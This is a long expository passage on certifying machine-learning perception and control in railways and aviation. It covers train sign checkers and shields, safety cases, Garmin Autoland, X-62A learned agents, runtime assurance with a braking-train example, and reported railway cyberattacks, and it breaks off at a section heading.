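In the German research project KI-LOK, a simple program checks the neural network's answer instead of looking for the object itself. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) tests this approach on three signals used in German shunting yards, where staff move trains at low speed. The signals look alike, but one means stop and the other two allow the train to proceed.

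The network sends the checker what Roßbach and Leuschel call a certificate, which contains the original picture, the location of the signal in it and the network's classification. The checker crops the picture to that location, converts it to greyscale and traces the outlines. It then looks for two separate shapes of similar size at the same angle, which should be about 0 degrees for the stop signal and 45 or 90 degrees for the others. If it cannot find them, it rejects the network's classification. The rules are short enough for engineers to verify by conventional means, although the program that Roßbach and Leuschel tested was an unverified prototype.

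They tested three versions of the network on 28,283 artificial pictures containing 43,638 signals. They made the pictures by pasting altered images of signals onto views from the driver's cab.

| Network | False detections without checker | False detections with checker | Signals found without checker | Signals found with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 58% | 50% |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 61% | 52% |
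| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 52% | 47% |

The checker removed almost all the false detections but also rejected some correct ones. It cannot help when a network misses a signal, and the networks missed about four in ten signals or more before the checker rejected anything.

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues then combined the checker with a second safeguard. They had already modelled a train in a shunting yard in the B language and proved that its steering logic was safe if perception was perfect. To this model they added a shield that stores the position of every signal. The shield ignores signals the network reports anywhere else, and it stops the train if the network reports no signal where one should be.

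Gruteser and colleagues simulated 500 journeys for each combination of safeguards, using a real neural network and pictures from videos of the line. They counted a journey as unsafe if it led to a situation where an accident could happen.

| Safeguards | Safe journeys | Average distance, in model units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6 |
| Checker only | 63.2% | 221 |
| Shield only | 82.8% | 248 |
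| Checker and shield | 63.0% | 217 |

The perfect safety score without safeguards is misleading, because the network repeatedly detected stop signals that were not there. The train halted almost immediately and never got far enough to be in danger. An assessment based only on safety would have favoured this version even though it did not work.

Adding the checker to the shield made the train less safe. Gruteser and colleagues traced the problem to signals that changed as the train approached. The network first correctly identified a signal as allowing the train to proceed, so the shield let it continue. The signal then changed to stop, and the network detected the change, but the checker wrongly rejected its answer. The shield no longer intervened, because the train had already detected a signal in the right place, and the train ran past the stop signal.

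The checker was good at its intended job of preventing false reports that the train may proceed. But when it rejected a correct report of a stop signal, it removed a warning. The voter that Haxthausen and colleagues proposed treats disagreement about a signal as a failure, and the kernel then stops the train. The checker instead discarded the disputed report and let the train continue. Exempting stop signals from the checker recovered most of the loss, and 80.4 per cent of journeys with the shield were then safe.

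None of these results is close to a certifiable rate, as Gruteser and colleagues acknowledge. The network was weak and trained on little data, and a better one would improve the figures. The interaction between the safeguards is harder to dismiss, because each had seemed beneficial on its own.

### The safety argument of safe.trAIn

Another German project, safe.trAIn, tried to write the safety case for a driverless regional train that uses machine learning to detect obstacles. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) presents the project's main results. Zeller and Schnitzer both work for Siemens, which builds such trains.

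The project began with a list of 22 safety concerns about machine learning, such as biased data, wrong labels and a poorly defined operational design domain. Engineers break each concern down into specific goals, set a measurable requirement for each goal where they can, and collect evidence that the system meets it. In the complete safety case, the developers argue that they have dealt with every concern on the list. An independent assessor reviews the safety case before the train enters service, and the railway monitors the system afterwards.

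Zeller and Schnitzer report that existing methods could deal with most of the concerns. Developers can test for robustness, measure the quality of their data, review design decisions and try out the system on its actual hardware. The project did not manage to demonstrate that it had dealt with four of them:

- **Synthetic data.** Computer-generated pictures differ from real ones, and the project could not show that the difference was harmless.
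- **Corner cases.** Engineers need a way to find the rare situations in which the network is unreliable, and a dependable way for the train to recognise an unfamiliar situation in service.
- **Uncertainty.** The project did not address how to show that the system deals safely with its own uncertainty.
- **Changing data.** Methods exist for noticing that conditions have drifted away from the training data, but the project had not applied them to the train.

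These gaps matter more than their number suggests because dangerous obstacles are rare, so developers depend heavily on synthetic images and corner cases to test for them. The argument also depends on the list of concerns being complete, which Zeller and Schnitzer do not claim. Experts have to set many of the thresholds by judgement because nobody can calculate how much a given amount of bias or fragility contributes to the risk of a collision.

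The project also chose a much less demanding target than Gleirscher and colleagues, whose limit was 10⁻⁷ per hour. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that safe.trAIn considered a failure probability of 1 per cent per demand appropriate, so the system could miss one obstacle in 100. The two targets are equivalent only if a train meets an obstacle about once in 11 years of continuous running. If it met one twice a day, a 1 per cent miss rate would produce more than 8,000 times as many failures per hour as the stricter limit allows.

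Whether certification is practical depends largely on the target miss rate. About 300 successful detections would demonstrate a miss rate of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, if the obstacles were representative. On the figures Gleirscher and colleagues use, one two-channel module would comfortably meet that target.

One argument for the lower target is that human drivers cannot prevent most of these collisions either. Thomas and Conrad cite a study which found that drivers could avoid only 30 per cent of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility. But they say it is unsettled whether human drivers should be the standard of comparison, partly because drivers' performance is hard to measure. Regulators and the public would also have to accept the lower target.

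Thomas and Conrad also point out that code coverage is weak evidence for a neural network. Testers of ordinary safety software use it to measure how much of the code their tests have run, since untested code may hide a fault. But a neural network runs nearly all its code for every picture, so a single random test can score highly while revealing almost nothing. Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions and testing each separately. They expect such methods to bring a machine-learning component to one of the lower integrity levels at best, with voters, monitors and other safeguards making up the difference.

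### The AutomatedTrain demonstration

The most advanced German demonstration so far, AutomatedTrain, avoided the certification problem by giving AI no safety role. Siemens Mobility, the railway company Deutsche Bahn and other partners ran the project with about 42.6 million euros of government support, according to Siemens Mobility. They presented it on 8 September 2026 in Berlin-Spandau, as reported in Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026).

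The project automated the short journeys that empty trains make between a depot and their first or last station. Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* describes how a Mireo regional train received a command to start, tested its own systems and travelled from the depot to its starting station without a driver. The train could detect obstacles on the way and react to them. Euronews' *Neues Projekt von Siemens* (2026) called this the first fully automated run in an open rail system, meaning one without the barriers that protect a driverless metro, although the site was a test field.

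The project's conditions were much narrower than those Haxthausen and colleagues had proposed. According to *AutomatedTrain* (2025), published by Germany's rail digitalisation programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the project covered trains without passengers running at up to 40 kilometres an hour on routes without level crossings. The European Train Control System supervised the train throughout, so the obstacle detector did not have to prevent collisions with other trains.

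The project did not plan to use AI or machine learning for any safety-relevant function. The sensors had to detect an object on the track but not identify it, because the system reacted in the same way to every kind of object. The train sounded its horn, braked normally or made an emergency stop, depending on where the object was. The system compared sensor detections with a digital map so that it could ignore fixed equipment beside the line. The project set SIL 1 for detecting people and objects within emergency braking distance, two levels below the one Gleirscher and colleagues had used. Machine learning could still help with tasks that did not affect safety, such as recognising high-visibility vests.

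This approach suits a slow train, which can stop for a cardboard box without much disruption. At higher speeds, unnecessary emergency stops are more disruptive and the sensors need a much longer range, so the case for using AI to recognise objects is stronger.

People still supervised the train remotely. During the demonstration, an operations centre sent the commands to drive to the platform and back (Digitale Schiene Deutschland, 2026). If the train stopped for an obstacle, staff at the control centre had to decide what to do next. The project ruled out an automatic restart because a person could judge more quickly and reliably whether it was safe to continue. In its announcement of the demonstration, Siemens did not state the speed the train reached or whether any staff were on board.

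The project also fitted obstacle detection to a second train, from the Stuttgart suburban network. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Vehicle Conversion AutomatedTrain* (2026) explains that the conversion did not affect the train's existing authorisation for service, so the detector could run passively during test runs on the national network.

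## Aircraft systems that take control from the pilot

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for help as a driverless train can, so if its only pilot loses consciousness, equipment has to take over or everyone on board will probably die. The FAA has certified a system for civil aircraft that does this by following a fixed procedure. The US Air Force has allowed machine-learned software to fly a fighter without a fixed procedure, but within limits that older, proven equipment enforced.

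### Garmin Autoland

Autoland, made by the American company Garmin, is the first certified system that can take over an aircraft in an emergency and land it without human help, as Daleo reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (2026). Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button. It can also start by itself, for example when the pilot stops responding. It then works through a set sequence:

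1. It takes full control of the aircraft.
2. It selects an airport and a runway.
3. It flies there, telling air traffic control by radio where it is and where it will land.
4. It lands and shuts down the engines, so that emergency crews can approach safely.
5. It tells the passengers how to leave the aircraft.

SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* explains that an ordinary autopilot holds an altitude or follows a route that the pilot has entered, whereas Autoland makes the remaining decisions of the flight. When the pilot is unconscious, there may be nobody on board who can overrule Autoland, which brings it close to direct command.

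Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, when two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air B200 from Aspen, Colorado, without passengers. According to a statement by the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. After a loss of pressure, the equipment first brings the aircraft down to 15,000 feet, then begins the landing sequence if the pilots do not intervene. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed the aircraft there safely.

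Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator told FlightGlobal that the pilots "consciously elected" to leave the system in control because flying conditions were difficult, and says they were ready to take over if anything went wrong. Autoland's radio call, quoted in King Air Magazine, still announced "pilot incapacitation" because the system had a fixed message for the emergency it was built for. The message was wrong about the situation, but the error did no harm.

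Most of this account comes from the operator, which has an interest in how the flight looks. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reports that the FAA confirmed the landing and said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control. The FAA also said it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board was collecting information to decide whether to investigate. When SlashGear covered the event, the FAA had issued no further statement since the day of the landing, and nobody had explained the loss of pressure.

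### What the approval of Autoland proves

The FAA first certified Autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600, more than five years before the landing near Denver. The evidence for approval must therefore have come from development and testing, not from emergencies in service. The FAA approves Autoland for particular aircraft models. Walsh counts more than 15 in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026), and the FAA added the single-engined Epic E1000 AX in September 2026 (Godlewski, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*, 2026). Railways similarly require a separate safety case for each station.

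The landing near Denver provides almost no statistical evidence of the system's reliability. One success in one attempt shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the system fails less than 95 per cent of the time. Showing at the same confidence level that it fails in no more than one emergency in 100 would take about 300 landings without a failure. A manufacturer could fly or simulate that many, because the aircraft handles the same way whether or not the pilot is conscious. Representative tests are harder to design for cyberattacks.

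Autoland could also take over when nobody needs it. Daleo reports only one recorded real-world activation, on a fleet that now exceeds 2,500 aircraft. If each aircraft flew 200 hours a year, a fleet of 2,500 would fly 500,000 hours a year. If owners reported every unwanted takeover, a year with no reports would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that unwanted takeovers happen less often than once in about 170,000 hours. A conscious pilot can take back control, which makes an unwanted takeover less dangerous.

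Garmin's Autoland shows that regulators can certify a machine that takes command. It is in public service on aircraft carrying passengers, and it can act when no person is able to supervise it. But an assessor can examine its whole procedure in advance, because Garmin set the criteria it uses to choose an airport and it does not devise new kinds of response.

Autoland would save lives even with a modest success rate, because if the only pilot is unconscious and no passenger can fly, the aircraft will otherwise crash. On a railway under attack, the usual alternative to AI control is to stop the trains, which is generally much safer than leaving an aircraft with nobody flying it. An AI would therefore have to perform far better than Autoland to justify taking command there.

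### The X-62A and its learned pilots

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to test experimental flight controls. DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the work, reported in *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that researchers loaded machine-learned agents into the aircraft in December 2022 and let them control it in flight.

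The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and ended with simulated dogfights against an F-16 flown by a person (DefenseScoop, 2024). The tests began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to head-on passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, engineers could fly an agent, update it and fly the new version within hours.

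Conventional certification reassesses safety-related changes, so it could not keep up with this pace. The Test Pilot School avoided the problem by not relying on the agents for safety. According to The Air Current, the X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. The engineers left this system unchanged when they installed the agents, so the evidence for it remained valid through every update.

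Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven robots", but he rated every test as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally. He said that after a trip, the aircraft still seems to be getting into trouble for a moment before it slowly recovers.

The safety pilots could also disconnect the agent, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it covers only the dogfights and does not show how often the automatic trips intervened. The 21 flights also provide little operating experience. If each lasted two hours and the software did not change between them, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that dangerous failures happen less than once in 14 hours.

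Kohler's article, which the Air Force published, presents the flights as proof that aviation can use this kind of AI safely, but they support a narrower claim. The Air Force permitted an experiment with trained test pilots on board and no passengers, and accepted the ordinary risk of flying a fighter. Nobody certified the agents for service or had to show that they would be safe without the trips and the pilot. The agents could choose their own manoeuvres but did not have direct command, because independent equipment could take control away from them.

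Tests since then have given the agents more to do. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that in April 2026, agents on the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to intercept another jet 27 times in eight flights. Agents in earlier tests had received simulated target data. A parallel programme installed another company's agent and tested extra safety rules to keep agents within limits set by the user, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Test pilots can still disengage the agent, according to The Aviationist's (2026) report on missile-evasion software for the aircraft.

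In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that the conversion did not change the jet's core software and that a test pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. The work is still experimental, but this approach makes it easier to repeat on other aircraft.

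### Runtime assurance

The safety trips are an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple verified monitor overrides a complex unverified controller before the controller exceeds safe limits. Runtime assurance checks a controller's next action, unlike the certificate checker on German shunting trains, which checked a neural network's detections.

The method also works when the unverified controller is a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had introduced in 2014, then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

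Hobbs and colleagues set out the general procedure, which repeats many times a second on a fast aircraft:

1. The primary controller, such as a neural network or a pilot, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to after one short step.
3. The monitor checks whether a backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, from a state in which it can still succeed.

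Let x be the current state, u the proposed command and F(x, u) the predicted next state. Let S be the set of all states from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. The switching condition is then:

*use u if F(x, u) is in S; otherwise use the backup.*

S must exclude states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but an accident can no longer be prevented, such as when a car is two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour.

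After switching to the backup controller, some designs return control to the primary controller as soon as its commands are safe again. Others keep the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a person checking the system. The F-16 system continues its recovery until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

### A braking train

For a train approaching an obstacle, the state consists of the distance d and the speed v. The backup applies full braking, which slows the train at a rate b. The train needs v²/2b to stop, so the safe set S contains every state in which

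d ≥ v² / 2b.

Hobbs and colleagues use the same condition for a vehicle approaching a wall. If the AI proposes an acceleration a for the next t seconds, the monitor must allow for the distance the train covers in that time and for its new speed. It accepts the command only if

d − vt − at²/2 ≥ (v + at)² / 2b.

Suppose the train is 240 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Full braking slows it at 1 m/s². The monitor checks once a second, and a faulty AI keeps requesting acceleration of 0.5 m/s².

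| Time | Distance and speed now | Distance and speed one second later, if the monitor accepts | Stopping distance from there | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 240.0 m, 20.0 m/s | 219.75 m, 20.5 m/s | 210.1 m | Accept |
| 1 s | 219.75 m, 20.5 m/s | 199.0 m, 21.0 m/s | 220.5 m | Brake |

The train starts braking 219.75 metres from the obstacle and stops about 10 metres short of it. If the monitor had waited one more second, the train would have hit the obstacle at about 24 kilometres an hour, despite full braking.

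If the model is correct, another induction proves that this always works. The train starts in S. Whenever the monitor accepts a command, it has checked that the next state is in S. Whenever the monitor brakes, the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the train remains in S. The proof contains no assumptions about the AI, so it would hold for a network with a trillion parameters or for commands chosen at random, whereas proofs about the ACAS Xu networks depended on those networks being tiny.

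A gentler monitor changes the command only as much as necessary. At the second check in this example, it would brake at about 0.5 m/s², just enough to keep the train in S. Hobbs and colleagues explain that such monitors avoid the jolt of an abrupt switch but need more computation.

Railways already use this idea under other names, in interlockings and train protection. The AI in the example could plan freely within fixed limits, as long as each command left the train able to stop.

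### What has to be true of the limits and the backup

The train's safe set fits in one line of algebra, but an aircraft's state has many more dimensions, and engineers often cannot calculate its full safe set. They can instead use a smaller set that they can prove safe, but the system then intervenes earlier than it needs to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that fixed approximations of this kind remain conservative for complicated systems. Engineers can also have the system simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation and check that it ends somewhere safe, as the F-16's ground-collision system does. Small errors in the model matter more when the simulated manoeuvre is longer.

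The monitor also needs a margin for the time between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of shrinking the safe set by the furthest the state could move in one step. The monitor's braking margin must also allow for the worst rail conditions the train might meet. If wet rails reduced the train's braking rate from 1 to 0.8 metres per second squared, it would need 263 metres to stop from 20.5 metres per second, instead of 210.

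During development of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, one pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers therefore made doing no harm the first requirement, not interfering with the pilot the second, and preventing collisions the third. They flew pilots towards the ground to find out when each felt compelled to pull up, and set the system to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible.

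Engineers can calculate safe railway limits for speed, braking and conflicting routes, but it is much less clear how they would calculate limits for a response to a cyberattack. They have no equation for predicting the result of restarting an interlocking computer or disconnecting part of its network while an intruder is still inside. Safety goals can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area. A system that avoids the ground first may let the aircraft cross the boundary. To protect a train in a smoke-filled tunnel, engineers would need a model of the smoke and a backup that did something other than stop the train.

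The backup, the monitor and the switch must all work, so designers usually keep them simple. The F-16 system has one manoeuvre, which pilots already know from training. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement on the Boeing 777, where a secondary controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that earlier design.

Some recent designs do not need a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks each of the backup's plans during operation and always keeps the last complete plan that passed. If the backup then produces a bad plan, the system follows the stored one to a safe state. In the paper's case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions within each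 group, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The approach still needs a correct checker, an accurate model and a safe state in which the stored plan can end.

The X-62A's backup includes a person, since a safety trip ends by handing the aircraft to a pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) describes a planned experiment with a neural-network wingman that had even more protection, combining a monitor for collisions and airspace boundaries, a set of safety trips and a safety pilot on one aircraft. A driverless train would have nobody on board to take over, so its backup would have to bring the train to a safe state without a person's help.

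Finally, the monitor needs accurate information about the system's real state. If it placed the braking train 20 metres further from the obstacle than it was, the train would brake too late and hit the obstacle at about 16 kilometres an hour, even if every calculation was correct. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that designers of traditional monitors often take this information for granted. A laser that measures distance may be enough to keep a robot from hitting anything, but a monitor that must treat pedestrians and vehicles differently may itself need machine learning to tell them apart.

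Designers can check that sensors are still reporting and that their values are plausible. The F-16 system does not start a recovery if equipment it depends on has failed, because a bad attitude reading might make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. However, an attacker who can corrupt sensor data will try to keep the values plausible. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the monitor adds components that can fail or be attacked.

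## Railway cyberattacks and the fixed response of stopping trains

Conventional signalling responds to most cyberattacks in the same way, by stopping the trains. An interlocking or onboard computer cannot distinguish a message lost to a broken cable from one lost to an intruder, and it responds to both by holding signals at danger or applying the brakes. Because this response never changes, engineers can specify and test it completely, but attackers can also rely on it.

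The *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*, a guide from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, lists the message problems covered by EN 50159, the European standard for safety messages. A message can be late, repeated, out of order, corrupted or lost, or it can come from someone posing as the proper sender. Designers add sequence numbers, time stamps and time limits, plus cryptographic codes on networks open to outsiders. The receiving computer discards any message that fails these checks. If no valid message arrives in time, the system typically falls back to its safe state.

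### False stop commands in Poland

In an emergency, Polish railway staff can send a radio signal, called radio-stop, that makes trains within range brake. In 2023, the receiving equipment did not check who had sent the signal.

At about 23:30 on 25 August 2023, a false radio-stop signal halted more than 20 trains near Szczecin, in north-western Poland. Traffic resumed at about 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. More false signals followed elsewhere that weekend, and Radio Gdańsk reported that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed. False alarms stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions on 29 August, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

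The trains braked as designed, and the reported harm was delay. The infrastructure operator, PKP PLK, said passengers had not been in danger. Police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a serving police officer, according to *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*. Some analysts would not call the incidents cyberattacks, because the senders apparently used the railway's own frequencies and did not have to break into a computer.

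In the short term, the operator could do little except restart the trains and report the false signals to the authorities. The lasting remedy is to replace the old radio with GSM-R, a digital railway radio that checks its users' identities. Poland had already planned this replacement. In Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*, a security expert explains that designers had not considered a stopped train a concern and that nobody had planned for deliberate, large-scale stoppages.

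### Brake commands on American freight trains

In July 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) disclosed a weakness in the radio link between the locomotive of an American freight train and a device on the last wagon that can apply the brakes from the rear. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) explains that the link does not properly check who sent a message, so an outsider could send the device brake commands, which might stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail.

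All versions of the protocol have the weakness, and three manufacturers have confirmed it in their devices. CISA rated its severity at 8.1 out of 10 on one version of the usual scale and 7.2 on a newer version. An attacker would have to be near the train to exploit it, and by September 2025 CISA had received no reports of anyone doing so.

The flaw is slow to fix because it is in a protocol that three manufacturers share. One of them, Siemens, has no software fix planned. The Association of American Railroads is pursuing new equipment and protocols to replace the old devices. In the meantime, CISA recommends general precautions, such as keeping control systems off the internet, but these do little against a radio transmitter beside the track.

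For certification, possible brake failure is more serious than a false stop. The Polish attackers forced trains to stop, which is the safe state for a train, but an attacker who disabled the brakes could keep a train from stopping.

### Attacks and failures in 2026

The largest attack on railway signalling reported in 2026 appears to have involved no hacking. From about 05:30 on 15 September, trains stopped or slowed across much of the Netherlands because people had placed material on the rails at around 30 locations, according to BNT's *Саботаж парализира железопътния транспорт в Нидерландия*. The material made the track detection equipment report trains where there were none, and signals turned red. Digi24's *Întrerupere majoră a traficului feroviar olandez, la oră de vârf, dimineața* (2026) reports that level crossings also failed, which disrupted road traffic. One train struck some of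 the material, but nobody was hurt.

Workers removed the material, but saboteurs returned to some of the cleared tracks that evening. *Rail sabotage* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the police and the security service were investigating and suspicion had fallen on radical farmers' groups.

An incident in Taiwan was closer to the Polish one. At 23:23 on 5 April, a false radio alarm reached the high-speed railway's control centre. The operator says three trains made emergency stops and normal service resumed 20 minutes later (Shan, 2026, *Student who allegedly disrupted rail network on bail*). Prosecutors counted four trains when they indicted a university student in October (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains*). The student claimed to have pressed the transmit button by accident. The railway had not changed the radio system's cryptographic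 keys for almost 19 years, according to Antena 3's *Un student a oprit trenurile de mare viteză din Taiwan*.

In February, attackers flooded the German railway company Deutsche Bahn with data requests. Bluewin's *La Deutsche Bahn touchée par une cyberattaque d'ampleur* (2026) describes a large attack, but it disrupted ticket booking and passenger information, not signalling.

A fault in Germany's GSM-R network stopped every train in the country on 23 June, and engineers took about 90 minutes to find and correct it, according to SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026), which found no evidence of an attack. GSM-R makes it harder for strangers to send false commands, but it also makes trains across a whole country depend on one network.

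### The safe state as a target

Fail-safe design makes trains easy to stop. A signal clears only if every check succeeds, so an attacker can cause disruption by disturbing a single check, but to cause a collision must defeat all the checks that would prevent it. If two computers must agree before a signal clears, an intruder needs control of both to clear it wrongly but only one to keep it red. Requiring a third computer to agree would make a collision harder to cause and a stoppage easier.

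Stopping trains can do great economic damage even if nobody is hurt. ITPro's *‘Hacking groups have the transport network firmly in their sights’* (2026) cites a KPMG estimate, published by the British government, that a major attack on the rail network could cost £1.8 billion in a week. Lost economic output accounts for about £1.4 billion of that, passenger delays for £281 million and direct costs to Network Rail, which runs the infrastructure, for £123 million.

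Stopping trains can also hurt people. *The risk assessment of ERTMS-based railway systems from a cyber security perspective* (Bloomfield, Bendele and colleagues, 2016) lists an emergency stop followed by an uncontrolled evacuation onto the track among the outcomes that could cause panic and loss of life. Passengers who climb down from a train may touch an electrified rail or walk in front of another train. In March 2018, passengers on stranded trains near Lewisham, in south-east London, climbed down onto track where the electrified rail was still live.

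Bloomfield and colleagues classify a train stopped indefinitely in a tunnel as causing only discomfort and dissatisfaction. That is reasonable if the air is clean and help is coming. A crowded train without ventilation is more dangerous, and a train in smoke may have to keep moving.

Safety engineers can often neglect the risk of stopping a train because emergency stops are infrequent. Suppose one stop in a million leads to a death. On a network with 1,000 emergency stops a year, we would expect one such death every 1,000 years. If an attacker could force 1,000 stops a day, we would expect one in less than three years.

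Stopping is still usually the right response. The Polish and Taiwanese trains could soon move again, and a train that ignored a genuine stop command might hit whatever the command was meant to protect. Engineers can also write exceptions for situations they foresee. On some railways, for example, a driver can override a passenger's emergency brake in a tunnel so that the train stops outside it. An assessor can examine such an exception like any other rule.

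### Why a hazard rate does not describe an attacker

Two features of random failure make very low hazard rates possible, and an attacker can remove both.

The first is independence. Duplicating a computer that fails once in 10,000 hours can make dangerous failures 5,000 times rarer, because a dangerous failure then requires the second computer to fail by chance before the system detects that the first has failed. An intruder who can take over one computer can probably take over an identical one within minutes, which would eliminate the 5,000-fold improvement.

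An attacker can also choose when to cause a fault. Suppose a fault makes a signal show green for a moment when it should be red, and another train is in the way for 36 seconds of every hour. A fault at a random time then has a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous, which reduces the pair's hazard rate from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This reduction doesn't apply to an attacker who can see where the trains are, because they will wait for those 36 seconds.

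An attacker can also create rare conditions. The faulty backup computer on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line took control only when two others were out of action. This would rarely happen by chance, but an intruder might be able to switch both off.

It is still possible to write an equation for attacks:

dangerous failures per hour = attacks per hour × chance that an attack succeeds.

However, both numbers on the right can change even when the equipment does not. The chance that an attack succeeds may be close to zero until someone discovers a flaw in the software, and then close to one at every site with the same software until the railway fixes the flaw. The number of attacks may rise as word of the flaw spreads.

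For example, suppose 1,000 identical interlockings run for 20 years without a dangerous failure, and attackers then use a newly discovered flaw to cause dangerous failures at 50 of them in one week. The average over the whole period is

50 / (1,000 × 20 × 8,766 hours) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is in the SIL 2 range. The figure is correct as an average, but it describes neither the quiet 20 years nor the week of the attack, and nobody could have calculated it beforehand.

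One objection is that a probability can express a degree of belief, so an analyst can always choose a number. NPSA partly accepts this, and suggests that analysts might estimate the risk from attackers up to a stated level of skill and rely on resilience and incident management against anyone more capable. The estimate then depends on who is likely to attack, which an intelligence agency can judge better than a signalling engineer. It may also change from month to month.

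Redundancy still has some value against attackers, because two channels with different designs may force an intruder to find two flaws. But each extra channel also gives the intruder another way in, and NPSA warns that the safety gain from redundancy may be "reduced or minimal" once engineers take this into account.

### Zones and security levels

Railway security engineers ask what kind of attacker a system should withstand. Their main method comes from IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems. They divide the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and control the connections between zones, called conduits. They then choose a security level for each zone.

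| Security level | What the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple methods, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources, specialist knowledge and strong motivation |

These levels resemble SILs only in their numbering, since they contain no failure rate. *Redefining rail systems verification and validation* (Bearfield, Van Gulijk and Thomas, 2022) also distinguishes redundancy, which provides a second unit in case the first fails, from zoning, which keeps an intruder in one part of the system, such as the passenger wi-fi, from reaching another, such as the brakes.

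CLC/TS 50701, a technical specification that CENELEC published in 2021, fits this method into the railway life cycle of EN 50126. It identifies the points in a project where security and safety staff need to exchange results. The International Electrotechnical Commission later began developing a worldwide railway standard, IEC 63452, based on the same approach.

NPSA's code guides safety engineers who have to apply such standards. It advises them to treat the whole system as open to attack unless they can guarantee that its network is isolated, and experience shows that isolation is hard to maintain for long. Breaking into a component that has no safety role should not let an intruder compromise one that does, and a key stolen from one train should not work on another.

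NPSA recommends preparing incident responses in advance, graded by severity, which staff can adapt to the actual attack. This saves time, which matters because one flaw can expose many systems at once. Attackers may also target the people and equipment handling the response. NPSA generally puts safety before security where they conflict. For example, a door lock that stays shut when it fails keeps intruders out but also traps people in a fire.

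### The security analysis of ERTMS

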